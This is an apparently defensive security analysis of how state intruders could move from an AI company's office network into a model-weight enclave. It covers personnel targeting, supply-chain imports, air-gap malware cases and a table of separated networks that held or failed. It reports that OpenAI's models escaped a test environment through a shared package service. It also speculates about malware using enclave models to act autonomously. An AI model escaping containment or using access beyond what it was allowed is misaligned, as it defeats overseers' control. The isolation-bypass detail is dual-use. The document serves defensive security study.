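An intruder who cannot get from an office laptop to the enclave can still use the office network to pick an employee to bribe or pressure. Calendars show who visits the guarded rooms, and chat messages may reveal who resents a manager or has been passed over for promotion. Expense claims, visa paperwork and messages about a sick relative can suggest what kind of pressure or payment might work.

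Reducing the number of people with access offers less protection against an intruder who targets specific people than against ordinary malware. If each engineer's laptop had an independent 2% chance of infection in a year, the chance of at least one infection would be about 55% with forty engineers and about 8% with four. These figures assume that infections occur at random, but an intruder who knows the four engineers' names can spend a year targeting them, their homes and their families.

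Vetting can make the problem worse if the company handles the results carelessly. A company following the SL5 draft would collect employees' disclosure forms and use personnel records to spot disgruntled staff. If it stores these files in its office personnel system, an intruder there can learn who has access to the weights and what their weaknesses are. The files should be in the enclave or in another system that the office network cannot reach.

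Some of this information is public. Engineers list their employers online, put their names on research papers and speak at conferences, so a state that started looking only on the day the enclave opened could identify many of them. The office intruder's advantage is access to private details, some of which go out of date as people change jobs, pay off debts or resolve disputes with their managers.

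A recruited engineer would still have to get two terabytes of weights out. The engineer would need to mislead or recruit a colleague, and then either smuggle out a drive or defeat the cap on outgoing data. An engineer who only wanted to help the intruder get in could attempt something smaller, such as bringing in an infected file with the software and data that the enclave needs.

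## Software, equipment and media carried into the enclave

An engineer can also carry in an infected file without knowing it. When the invented company opens its enclave, much of the software on the new machines is already years old. Engineers have been adding to the training program in the office code-hosting service since the company began. The operating system, the chip drivers and hundreds of free packages (ready-made pieces of software) come from outside the company.

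| What comes in | Usual source | What an office intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| System images, which are ready-made copies of an operating system and its programs | The company's engineers | Add a program that every new machine will then run |
| Training code | The office code-hosting service | Change the code, now or years before the enclave opens |
| Packages | Public collections, often through the company's own package server | Swap a package on that server |
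| Datasets | The web, data sellers and human reviewers | Add a file that exploits a flaw in the program reading it |
| Configuration | Files that engineers keep in the office | Loosen a setting or name an extra administrator |
| Firmware | Hardware makers | Replace the file after an engineer downloads it |
| Monitoring tools | Security and software firms | Alter a tool that will run with wide privileges |
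| Updates to all of these | The same sources | Try again |

Imports continue after the enclave starts operating. RAND recommends that production systems at SL3 and above install critical security updates within seven days. An enclave must therefore import software often or run software with known flaws. The deadline also gives the people who check imports a reason to hurry.

### One change to the training code

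Suppose a researcher at the invented company rewrites forty lines of the training program so that it saves checkpoints more often. The change goes through six stages:

1. The researcher writes it on an office laptop and sends it to the code-hosting service.
2. Two colleagues read the forty lines and approve them.
3. A build server combines the new code with the rest of the program and with outside packages, and turns everything into a file that the training machines can run.
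4. A signing service adds a cryptographic signature to the file.
5. An engineer copies the file to a disc and carries it to the guarded room.
6. An import station, a computer that only checks incoming files, verifies the signature. Test machines that hold no weights then run the program.

| Stage | What an office intruder could do | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Add a line before the researcher sends the change | Reviewers who read every changed line |
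| Review | Approve a change with stolen accounts | A waiting period, and approval from separate machines |
| Build | Swap files after the review | A second build on an independent machine |
| Signing | Have an altered file signed, or steal the key | A signing key kept off the office network, and a rule to sign only files that match the second build |
| Disc | Replace the file or add another | The signature check at the import station |
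| Test machines | Rely on code that stays inactive during tests | Close reading of the code; limits on what the program can do beside the weights |

At SL3, RAND asks for two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled several engineers' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight, while the engineers slept.

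Neither measure helps if the intruder alters the program after the review, as happened at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. In the 2024 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nevo explained that the company's developers saw only the legitimate code they had written, while the intruders switched files during the build. The intruders tested their malware on the company's servers for months. About 18,000 organizations then installed the altered software as an ordinary update, and the intruders picked more than 200 of them for further attack.

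Those updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file matches the code the reviewers read. To check for that match, the invented company could rebuild the program on a machine that has never been on the office network and compare the two files bit by bit. Engineers would first have to remove harmless differences, such as time stamps. They would also need a clean copy of the compiler, the program that translates the code, because two builds made with the same altered compiler would match despite the alteration.

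At SL4, RAND also wants all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, a standard for tracing how software was built. But RAND warns that the standard does not cover the packages a program depends on. It also does not rule out tampering with the source code or malicious code from the supplier.

### Code older than the enclave

An office intruder could not reach code that researchers write in the SL5 draft's outer zone. But the company still has to import its existing code when the enclave opens, and an intruder may have had years to alter that code.

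Suppose the company has two million lines of its own code and reviewers can read 300 lines an hour. Reading all of it would take about 6,700 hours, or four months for a team of ten. A company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford this. AI models can read the code too, and OpenAI already uses its own models to search its research infrastructure for vulnerabilities. The outside packages would take longer to read. If they contain 50 million lines, the same team would need more than eight years.

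Planted code may also disappear before the enclave opens. AI companies often rewrite their training programs, so an engineer may delete the altered lines without noticing anything wrong. The intruder can put them back only if they still have access.

RAND recommends regularly comparing software with a "gold image", a protected reference copy. This detects changes an intruder makes after the company creates the copy. If the company creates it from files an intruder has already altered, the comparisons won't detect those alterations. The company therefore needs to build the reference copy from reviewed code on clean machines, not from the software the office is running on the day of the move.

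### Packages, data and equipment from outside

A state can also tamper with software before it reaches the AI company. RAND describes an attack on a prerelease version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for training AI models, in which a malicious package replaced one of the toolkit's components and took sensitive data from infected systems. In 2018, attackers added cryptocurrency-stealing code to a popular package for web developers. The code went unnoticed for nearly two months, during which people downloaded the package eight million times. The malware that infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 also arrived in packages.

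An attacker can poison a public package without a foothold in the AI company's office, but a foothold helps. It lets the attacker see which packages and versions the company uses. An attacker who also controls the company's package server can alter a package for that company alone. This is less risky for the attacker than poisoning a public package, which thousands of strangers may inspect.

At SL4, RAND recommends allowing only a short list of programs that have each passed a thorough security review. It expects popular AI toolkits to fail this review because they depend on so many other packages, and thinks securing them or writing replacements would take a very significant effort. At SL5, the company would accept software and hardware only from its own staff or an extremely reliable supplier. An AI company would find this hard to do quickly because its researchers adopt new tools all the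 time.

Datasets are too large for people to read. RAND repeats a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. If all of that were plain text, it would fill about 3.3 billion pages, which would take one person more than 6,000 years to read at a page a minute. Text is less dangerous than a program because a machine does not normally run it. The company can reduce the danger further by converting every file to a simple format before import, which removes hidden programs and makes it harder to exploit flaws in the software that reads the data. However, conversion leaves the words intact, so if AI agents in the enclave read the data, a sentence addressed to them could work as a prompt injection.

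New equipment comes with firmware that the people installing it can rarely read. At SL4, RAND calls for an audit of the source code for all hardware, and it identifies network cards and AI chips as particularly large gaps. Small accessories need control too. According to RAND, a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer costs as little as $180. An intruder in the office network cannot put such a cable in a shipment, but can read purchase orders to learn what each supplier will deliver and when.

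### Shared services and OpenAI's redesign

If the office and the cluster both use the same package server, it creates a path between them, even though they have no direct link and the company may believe they are separate.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models used a shared internal service that supplied software packages to get out of a test environment with no direct internet access. The models were moving outward to try to complete a test, unlike a state intruder trying to get in. The incident is still relevant to the enclave because every training cluster needs software packages.

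*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if programs can reach shared services, cloud systems or private links that lead outside. It announced several changes to its research network:

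- Programs may connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and OpenAI is limiting indirect paths to anywhere else.
- High-risk programs get no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a service that supplies cached web content for particular tasks.
- Those programs run inside two separate layers of network isolation, one around the program and one around the cluster.
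- Technical controls are meant to stop programs and compromised services from changing their own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these programs can still reach.

OpenAI had already removed the package service from the test environment in July. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that an intruder or a model may take over any single machine or service, and aims to leave few or no ways out even if a whole cluster is compromised. It also plans to have its models test the barriers regularly, because several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open an unintended gap.

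OpenAI's setup is strict segmentation rather than an air gap, because some supporting services remain and OpenAI may still let other research programs fetch live web pages, case by case. A company could apply the same reasoning to an office intruder, who would want to send something into the enclave. It would list every service that both the office and the enclave can reach, such as package servers, time servers, license checks and backup systems, and give the enclave its own copy of each. Engineers could then fill the enclave's package server from checked discs.

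### Malware built for air-gapped networks

An air gap removes the shared server, so people carry packages in on discs or drives. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware built to communicate across air gaps and counted 17 frameworks, or sets of programs that work together, over 15 years. Four came to light in the first half of 2020.

All 17 malware frameworks that ESET studied were for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and used USB drives to carry data across the air gap. University researchers have shown that a computer can also leak data through sound or radio signals, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used such a method.

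Most of the frameworks required the attackers to first infect a computer with an internet connection. Where ESET could tell how they had done this, they had used ordinary methods such as malicious email attachments. The malware then waited for somebody to insert a USB drive and added harmful files to the drive, which a legitimate user later plugged into an isolated computer. In rarer cases no connected computer was involved, which ESET interprets as a sign that the attackers had a helper on site.

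An intruder in an AI company's office can try the same thing if engineers prepare their import discs on an office computer. If the engineers use a machine that has never been on the office network, the intruder must first reach that machine.

Nobody knows how many such attacks failed or remain undiscovered, so the count of 17 cannot be used to work out how often they succeed. Several of the frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them. Security firms find new malware largely through reports that their products send back, and an isolated computer sends none. ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents. The focus on Windows may offer an AI company some protection, since training clusters generally run Linux, but a state that wants the weights can write malware for Linux too.

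In 2008, malware called agent.btz infected computers at the US Department of Defense. RAND traces the infection to a USB device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East, and says it led to the creation of US Cyber Command. The person who found the device probably carried the malware in unwittingly. Some researchers attribute agent.btz to Turla, a Russian espionage group, but ESET notes that others are not convinced.

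Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News report that a mechanic brought it in on a USB device and plugged the device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. According to the report, the attackers set up several front companies to get that one mechanic into the plant and attacked five of the plant's vendors beforehand. If the report is right, an agent deliberately carried the code across the air gap after months of preparation outside the plant.

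### GoldenJackal and later cases

In 2024, ESET described two sets of tools used by a group called GoldenJackal. The group used one against a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and the other against a government organization in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not link the group to a particular state, though one detail in the code suggested that its developers might speak Russian.

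In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, a USB drive carried malware from a connected computer to an isolated one. The drive brought back a description of the isolated computer, which the malware sent to the attackers. They could then choose further programs for the drive to carry in on its next trip. Another tool on the connected computer collected documents from the drive and sent them out.

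ESET did not see the program that first copied the malware to the drive, or the one that must have copied documents from the isolated computer. It also does not know how the group got into the connected computers. ESET says one of the tools that spread by USB drive in the later European Union attack could be used against isolated computers but was not built specifically for them.

*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the newest public case, a campaign that the security firm Zscaler discovered in December 2025. A group backed by North Korea used removable media to infect isolated systems and pass commands and information between them. Security Affairs' *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* adds that one of the tools gathered files for removal and kept its commands in hidden folders on USB drives. State groups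 are still investing in this method almost two decades after agent.btz, presumably because people still carry drives between networks.

Simple measures can block much of what these tools do. More than three quarters of the 17 frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows starting a program automatically from a drive. ESET (2021) recommends removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning every drive before it enters, and preventing computers from running programs directly from removable media. RAND's suggestions for SL4 include filling unused ports with epoxy. These measures would not stop a program that has passed review and carries a valid signature, because the enclave is supposed to run it.

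### How RAND judges attacks on isolated networks

RAND considers an isolated network harder to attack than a connected one but finds "significant precedent" for such attacks. In its view, the only special difficulty is reaching the computer, either with an infected drive or in person. The attacker then has to get a program to run, which is broadly the same task as on any other computer.

That judgment fits the embassy better than it fits the SL5 draft. An office worker at an isolated Windows computer can open a file from a drive and start a program by mistake. In a weight enclave, the chips and servers would run only programs with a valid signature, so an attacker who reached the machine would still need a way to run code on it. RAND's view applies more directly to the draft's outer zone, where people write and run new code all day.

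RAND also warns that isolated networks do not always stay isolated. Many classified US networks run automatic tests to see whether they can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. RAND does not break the figure down by network or say how long the events lasted, so we cannot calculate a failure rate for a single air gap from it. The figure does show that people who handle state secrets under strict rules still make accidental connections.

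Attackers can try to cause mistakes that break the enclave's isolation. RAND describes an attacker who disrupts an important service so that engineers, under pressure to repair it, connect an outside device to the isolated network. At Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND would forbid that connection even if a critical system stayed down.

To catch accidental links, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected area that constantly tries to contact an outside server. If it succeeds, the company knows that the area is no longer isolated. This test detects network connections but not drives that people carry in.

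### Code in, control and data out

An attacker may get a program into the isolated network, keep control of it afterwards, or get a large amount of data out. People who cite air-gap attacks often treat these three achievements as one. Stealing weights always requires the third, and the public cases provide the least evidence for it.

| Case | Getting code in | Keeping control | Getting large data out |
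|---|---|---|---|
| agent.btz, 2008 | Yes | Not clear from RAND's brief account | No evidence of it |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Not needed for the sabotage | Not needed for the sabotage |
| GoldenJackal, 2019 | Tools built for it | Yes, one drive journey at a time | Tools for recent documents |
| APT37, 2025 | Tools built for it | Yes, through commands on drives | Tools that gathered files, with no amount reported |

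Ramsay, a malware framework that ESET discovered in 2020, collected documents on infected computers and spread by attaching itself to programs on removable drives. But Schneier reports in *Ramsay Malware* that ESET could not determine how Ramsay's operators retrieved the documents from isolated systems.

In about half of the 17 frameworks ESET studied, the malware carried out fixed tasks and sent results back on a drive, so the attackers could not correct a mistake or respond to what they learned. The other half could receive commands, but most accepted only a few simple ones.

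Controlling an isolated computer by USB drive is also slow. If a drive made one round trip a week, attackers using GoldenJackal's method would learn about the computer at the end of the first week and might receive their first documents at the end of the second. The invented company could prevent these round trips by importing files only on write-once discs and destroying the discs inside the enclave. Harmful code might still get in, but it could not use those discs to send data out.

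Attackers may need less control over their malware in future. OpenAI's models got out of the test environment without a person directing each step, and an enclave contains capable models and the chips to run them. Malicious code that gained use of one of those models could perhaps adapt to its surroundings without waiting for a drive to bring new instructions. No known air-gap malware has done this, and signature checks and limited permissions would make it harder.

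An attacker who controls code inside the enclave still has to get the weights out. One of GoldenJackal's later tools generally ignored files larger than 20 megabytes. Split into files of that size, the illustrative 2-terabyte model would fill 100,000 files, or 10,000 after tenfold compression. That limit was a design choice suited to stealing documents, and a modern drive can hold the whole model. But the attacker would have to get such a drive into the enclave, fill it unnoticed and get it out.

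RAND's SL5 rules for physical media require several people to approve anything that leaves the enclave, and they limit each storage device to a hundredth of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for the illustrative model. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month by all routes combined. An attacker who used the entire allowance would need 40 months to remove the uncompressed model, or four months to remove the compressed one.

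Most transfers involve small files on small drives, but moving a whole model between two weight enclaves requires encrypted drives that hold far more data. An attacker who stole those drives would need only the key, which is small enough for known air-gap malware to carry. The same GoldenJackal tool that skipped large files took any file with a word such as "pass", "login" or "key" in its name. The company should never store the key as an ordinary file. It could keep the key inside hardware at each end that decrypts the weights without revealing the key, and send the drives with two people who have no access to that hardware.

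## How often separation has stopped state intruders

Past attacks on separated networks offer a rough check on these defenses. The useful cases are those where a state intruder already had a foothold on one side of a barrier and wanted something on the other.

### Which cases count

A case counts if it meets four conditions:

1. A government, the victim or an investigator has publicly linked the intruder to a state.
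2. The intruder already controlled a machine or account outside the barrier, either at the victim or at a company connected to it.
3. The network behind the barrier held something the intruder plausibly wanted.
4. There is a public account of whether the intruder got through.

The barrier counts as having failed if the intruder reached a machine behind it or obtained what it protected, by any route, including a hand-carried drive. It counts as having held if investigators found no sign of either. A campaign against many similar sites counts as one case.

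| Year | Target | State blamed | Separation | Outcome | What carried the intruder across, or whether it tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | US and Israel | Air gap | Failed | A mechanic's USB device, according to a press report |
| 2015 | Ukrainian power companies | Russia | Firewall | Failed | Remote access with stolen logins |
| 2016 | South Korean military | North Korea | Separate intranet | Failed | A server connected to both networks |
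| 2017 | Wolf Creek nuclear plant, US | Russia | No direct connection | Held | Accounts differ on whether it tried |
| 2017 | Petro Rabigh refinery, Saudi Arabia (Triton) | Russia | Firewall and buffer zone | Failed | Faulty settings, remote access and a stolen administrator login |
| 2019 | Kudankulam nuclear plant, India | North Korea | Air gap | Held | No attempt reported |
| 2021–2023 | Microsoft's signing key (Storm-0558) | China | Isolated production network | Failed | Unproven; perhaps an error that let the key out |
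| 2023–2024 | Microsoft's customer systems (Midnight Blizzard) | Russia | Separation from the corporate network | Held, as of March 2024 | Unclear |
| 2024 | MITRE's main network, US | China | Separation from a research network | Held | It tried and failed |
| 2025 | Polish wind and solar farms | Russia | Subnets divided by a firewall | Failed | Control of the firewall |
| 2025 | Polish heat and power plant | Russia | Firewall and private mobile network | Failed | The mobile network and a default password |

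These rules exclude several cases from earlier sections. GoldenJackal has no established link to a state, and criminals carried out the May 2026 attack that infected two OpenAI devices. The public evidence on APT37's 2025 campaign mainly covers its tools, not what it obtained from a particular victim. The thieves who robbed Bybit did not have to enter a separate network.

Seven of the 11 barriers failed. The four that held are harder to interpret, because only one of them clearly withstood an attempt.

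### Barriers that reportedly held

The intruders at Wolf Creek, a nuclear power plant in Kansas, posed as job applicants. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, and their accomplices had broken into a Michigan construction company and created email accounts there for fictitious employees. In May 2017, they used such accounts to send a control engineer's résumé to eight people at Wolf Creek. Opening the attachment could make a computer send the user's name and scrambled password to a server the group controlled.

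On May 11, the group entered the plant's business network through one employee's account. It used the account dozens of times over the next week and planted programs that collected more logins. By May 18, it had a second account, which it used until May 29. The indictment describes the business network as "not directly connected" to the plant's industrial control devices. JD Supra's *Hackers Target U.S. Power Plants* reports that Wolf Creek officials also said the two networks were separate and that the breach had not affected any operating systems at the plant.

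The group had been interested in American nuclear power for years. In 2012, it viewed an International Atomic Energy Agency web page that discussed Wolf Creek and other organizations. That December, it attacked a nuclear consulting firm's website and obtained the logins of more than 10,000 users, including some Wolf Creek staff.

It is unclear whether the group tried to reach the control systems in 2017. Yonkers Times' *Russian Military Hackers Charged in Attacks on US Energy Companies* quotes an FBI agent who investigated the case and thought the group wanted only to gain and keep access for later use. If so, the group never tested the separation at Wolf Creek. But Claims Journal (2022) reports that Britain's Foreign Office said the hackers had targeted the systems controlling the plant and "failed to have any negative impact". The indictment lists many of the group's actions in the business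 network but no attempt on the control systems.

The operator of Kudankulam, India's largest nuclear plant, at first denied that an attack had occurred. According to the Arms Control Association's *Cyberattack Hits Indian Nuclear Plant*, it also said that no cyberattack on the plant's control system was possible. A day later, it confirmed that malware had infected a computer. In a statement reproduced by Onmanorama (2019), it said the computer was on an internet-connected administrative network isolated from the critical internal network. Computing's *North Korean malware detected in India's Kudankulam nuclear facility* links the malware to North Korea.

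The operator later called its critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019). But Pukhraj Singh, a former employee of India's signals-intelligence agency who had alerted the government to the intrusion, said the intruders had hit "extremely mission-critical targets". He also said they had access at the level of a domain controller, the server that manages a network's logins.

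The two accounts are partly compatible, because a domain controller for the administrative network might not control anything in the reactor's network. But the evidence that the isolation worked comes from the operator and India's Department of Atomic Energy, which both had reasons to reassure the public. Neither described an attempt to get from one network to the other.

The MITRE case is better evidence that separation can work. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs a network called NERVE for research with outside partners. Anvilogic's *MITRE Offers Initial Findings of the Cyberattack on Its NERVE Network* (2024) dates the intrusion to as early as December 31, 2023. The intruder got in through two zero-days in a VPN product, and MITRE blamed a Chinese state group.

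According to SecurityWeek, the intruder hijacked login sessions to bypass multi-factor authentication, then used a compromised administrator account to move into the software that ran NERVE's virtual machines. It also installed back doors and collected logins. Anvilogic reports that MITRE found the intruder had tried and failed to move to other resources. When MITRE disclosed the intrusion in April 2024, it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached its core enterprise network.

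This intruder had previously unknown software flaws to exploit, controlled an administrator's account and tried to go further, yet the barrier apparently held. Public accounts give little detail about the failed attempts, so it is hard to judge how determined the intruder was. MITRE was also protecting its main business network from intruders in a research network, which is the reverse of an AI company's enclave, where a research system has to be protected from intruders in the business network.

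### Barriers that failed

In 2016, intruders entered the South Korean military's intranet, which was supposed to have no connection to the internet, but a server at the military's data center was connected to both. The intruders spread their malware through the system that distributed antivirus updates. The defense ministry blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

A South Korean lawmaker later said that the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including war plans. That is about the size of the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples after tenfold compression, which would take up 200 gigabytes. The intruders had a live connection to the internet, which let them take out far more data than known air-gap malware has carried out on drives. An accidental connection to an enclave could let an intruder do the same, unless a hardware cap limited the flow.

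Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) uses public sources to reconstruct the 2017 attack on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. A firewall separated the office network from the plant, with a buffer zone between them for machines that both sides needed to reach. The overall design was apparently correct, but the company had configured the buffer zone poorly.

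The intruders crossed in several steps:

1. By May 2017, they were in the office network, which they had entered through another badly configured firewall. The security firm Mandiant put them there at least a year before they reached the plant's safety system.
2. They took over the company's VPN, worked outside office hours to avoid attention, and got through the buffer zone.
3. Around May 29, they used a historian, a server that stores measurements from the plant, together with a stolen administrator login to reach an engineer's workstation.
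4. From there, they installed malware called Triton on the controllers that shut the refinery down when conditions become dangerous.

Companies often let office staff use a historian to see how a plant is performing without touching its controls. Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the intruders also read the historian's records to learn about the safety system. A server that collects monitoring data from a training cluster could help an intruder in both ways.

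Petro Rabigh had trouble removing the intruders after discovering them. E&E News reports that the company changed passwords and began sending login codes to employees' phones. The intruders still had access to the office network, and they changed phone numbers in the company's contact lists so that the codes came to them. The FBI says they later got back into a file server to find out how the facility had responded. An AI company could have the same problem if it repairs its enclave's defenses using contact records from a compromised office network.

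In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that an employee of a research institute tied to Russia's defense ministry and co-conspirators also tried and failed in 2018 to hack an American company that ran similar refineries. The table omits this attempt because the attackers never gained the necessary foothold.

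The 2018 intrusion at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is missing because NASA's inspector general did not name a country behind it, although he treated the intruder as an advanced persistent threat, a term often used for state-backed groups. The intruder used an outside user's account to steal about 500 megabytes of data and went unnoticed for about 10 months. An unauthorized Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, gave the intruder a way into the network, and poor segmentation made it easier to move around.

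In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign whose victims included the laboratory. The prosecutors did not publicly connect the men to this theft, so the case does not meet the first condition. Otherwise, it would count as an eighth failure.

### Poland, December 2025

The most detailed recent evidence comes from cyberattacks in Poland on December 29, 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

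At each farm, a single device served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote users. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page, and logging in didn't require multi-factor authentication. Many farms had divided their networks into subnets, but the intruders had administrator rights on the device that kept the subnets apart. They probably used those rights to get the login of a remote user who could reach every subnet. If there had been no such user, they could have changed the device's settings to give themselves the same access.

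Inside, they used altered firmware to damage controllers that had default passwords. Some controllers could check the firmware's signature, but nobody had turned that check on. The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the grid operators.

The farms only loosely meet the table's second condition for inclusion, because the intruders' foothold was on the barrier itself. The case is still relevant to a training cluster segmented by firewalls.

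A second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, had its turbine shut down the same morning. The staff initially thought that a contractor had made a mistake, because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and decided to investigate, which took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intruders' route:

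1. The intruders entered a wind farm through its firewall and found a mobile router there.
2. The router had a SIM card for a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. The intruders logged in to the router and used it to enter this network.
3. From December 18, they scanned the private network and found a controller at the heat and power plant. It still had its default administrator password.
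4. They used the controller to enter the plant's industrial network, which they explored for a week.
5. On December 29, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down the steam turbine and the water treatment system.

The intruders twice failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, three days apart. They did not need that access because they had already come in through the controller. Operators restored the equipment quickly enough that no customers lost heat or electricity.

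The grid operator required its own systems to communicate with each site over a simple serial link, which made it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to attack the operator. But it set no requirements for the router's administration page, and its private network allowed any device to contact any other. CERT Polska found that this setting was common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere. It now advises companies to trust such a network no more than the internet if they cannot control or check its settings.

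An AI data center may have similar links to outside firms that maintain its power supply, cooling or building controls. If one of those systems is also connected to the cluster's management network, an intruder might reach the cluster through one of these firms without passing through the company's office network.

The intrusion at the large heat plant lasted longer. CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March 2025, including logins to a jump host and the domain controller. The intruder took screenshots, looked at files on machines with "scada" (industrial control software) in their names, and copied the whole login database in July. CERT Polska thought the evidence suggested that the same group returned in late 2025, but could not fully confirm it.

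In the later intrusion, the attackers entered through remote-access accounts that did not require two-factor authentication. Some of these accounts had shortcuts to a jump host with the password saved. On December 29, the attackers used the domain controller to send data-wiping malware to the plant's computers. Security software, rather than segmentation, prevented most of the damage by detecting changes to decoy files and stopping the malware on more than 100 machines. This attack is not in the table because CERT Polska does not describe a barrier between the office systems and the machines with industrial control software.

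CERT Polska linked the attacks to the group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly because the hacked servers and routers used in them closely resembled that group's infrastructure. American prosecutors use the same names for the FSB unit they charged over Wolf Creek. If both attributions are correct, the unit that apparently stayed in the American plant's business network in 2017 was willing and able to cross into Polish industrial networks eight years later. It may therefore have stayed there because of its orders rather than because the barrier was too strong.

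### Surveys of industrial networks

Security firms see many more networks than the table covers. Dragos, which sells monitoring software and advice to industrial companies, found segmentation problems in 77% of its consulting projects in 2021, 50% in 2022 and 28% in 2023. The rate may have fallen because customers improved their networks or because the mix of customers changed. Companies that hire such consultants are not a random sample, and Dragos has a commercial interest in drawing attention to weak networks.

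These figures also measure weaknesses rather than intrusions. A firewall with one careless rule counts as a problem even if no intruder ever finds that rule. Conversely, a consultant who checked the Polish heat plant's main firewall might have approved it and missed the controller on the mobile network.

In the training institute SANS's 2025 survey of people who work in industrial security, half of the reported incidents began with unauthorized external access. Some of these may not have begun in the office network, because a supplier's remote connection can lead straight into a plant. The figure may also be biased, because respondents chose to take part and could report only incidents they knew about, and security vendors sponsor the institute's surveys.

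Official data also have gaps. In 2023, the US National Security Agency and CISA listed poor network segmentation among the ten most common configuration mistakes their teams found, but did not say how often they found it. CISA's published break-in tests are more informative about barriers because the testers tried to cross them.

None of these sources records how often a state intruder with a foothold tried to enter a separated network and failed. Surveys of how well plants segment their networks don't measure this, because intruders could rarely have crossed even if half of all plants had weak segmentation, and the most capable could usually have crossed even if most plants had good segmentation.

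### Why the table gives no failure rate

Seven failures in 11 cases is 64%, but reasonable changes to the rules produce very different results:

| Change to the rules | Barriers that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Leave out the three barriers that held without a clear attempt | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Leave out Storm-0558 and the Polish farms as doubtful | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Count the 30 Polish farms separately | 36 of 40 (90%) |
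| Add 50 imaginary successes that nobody reported | 7 of 61 (11%) |

The last change has the largest effect, and nobody knows how often separation has stopped an intruder without anyone reporting it. When an intruder looks for a way into a separated network and gives up, the victim may never notice. A company that does notice has little reason to publish the details. The indictment over Wolf Creek remained sealed until March 2022, nearly five years after the intrusion.

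Failures also go unreported, because governments classify some of them and others look like accidents. At Petro Rabigh, the malware accidentally shut down part of the plant in June 2017. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the intruders remained inside for another two months. According to E&E News, the August shutdown that led to their discovery was probably also unintended. If the malware had worked as planned, the crossing might have remained secret until someone used it.

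CERT Polska (2026) disclosed the attack on the smaller Polish plant in August, about seven months after it happened, so a table compiled in July would have omitted it. The intruders had also damaged the controller they used, wiped the router and reset the wind farm's firewall. Investigators could reconstruct the route partly because the mobile network operator had kept logs and the router retained a record of logins after the reset.

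Sabotage is easier to notice than theft. Five of the seven failures in the table involved attacks on equipment, and four of those five visibly interrupted electricity, industrial production or communication. Someone stealing model weights would try not to disturb anything. Successful thefts from separated networks may therefore be more common than the table shows, though failed attempts would be just as hard to notice.

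Industrial networks also differ from training clusters. Many plants use equipment that is decades old, and the Polish substations were unstaffed. A new enclave can have modern hardware, no default passwords and round-the-clock staff, so it should be harder to enter than most of the networks in the table. But industrial controllers tend to exchange small, regular messages, which makes unusual traffic easier to spot. A training cluster moves enormous amounts of data and runs code that researchers keep changing, so an intruder inside one may find it easier to hide.

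### How the intruders crossed

The routes are more informative than the failure rate. There is at least a partial account of the route in six of the seven failures, and in all six the intruders used access or a connection that the victim or another organization had set up:

- At Natanz, a mechanic reportedly had permission to enter the plant.
- In Ukraine, employees used the same remote access as the intruders.
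- In South Korea, a server had connections to both networks.
- At Petro Rabigh, the VPN and the historian were parts of the normal system.
- The Polish farms used their firewalls to let maintenance staff in remotely.
- The Polish heat plant's controller was on the private mobile network so that it could communicate with the grid operator.

Faulty settings made several of these routes easier to use. None of the public accounts shows an intruder using an unknown software flaw (a zero-day) to break through a well-configured barrier. The Petro Rabigh intruders had a zero-day, but they used it on the safety controllers after crossing the barrier. The MITRE intruder used two zero-days to enter the outer network but failed to get further. The Polish farms may be an exception, because some of their firewalls had serious flaws in the past and the intruders erased most of the logs.

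This pattern could partly reflect what investigators can find, since a stolen login often leaves a record and a carefully used zero-day may not. States also have little reason to use a valuable zero-day on a barrier they can cross with a password. If an AI company removed every easier route, the most capable states might start using zero-days against its enclave. The table therefore suggests what a company should fix first, but it provides little evidence of how a very well-built enclave would fare against a state's best effort.

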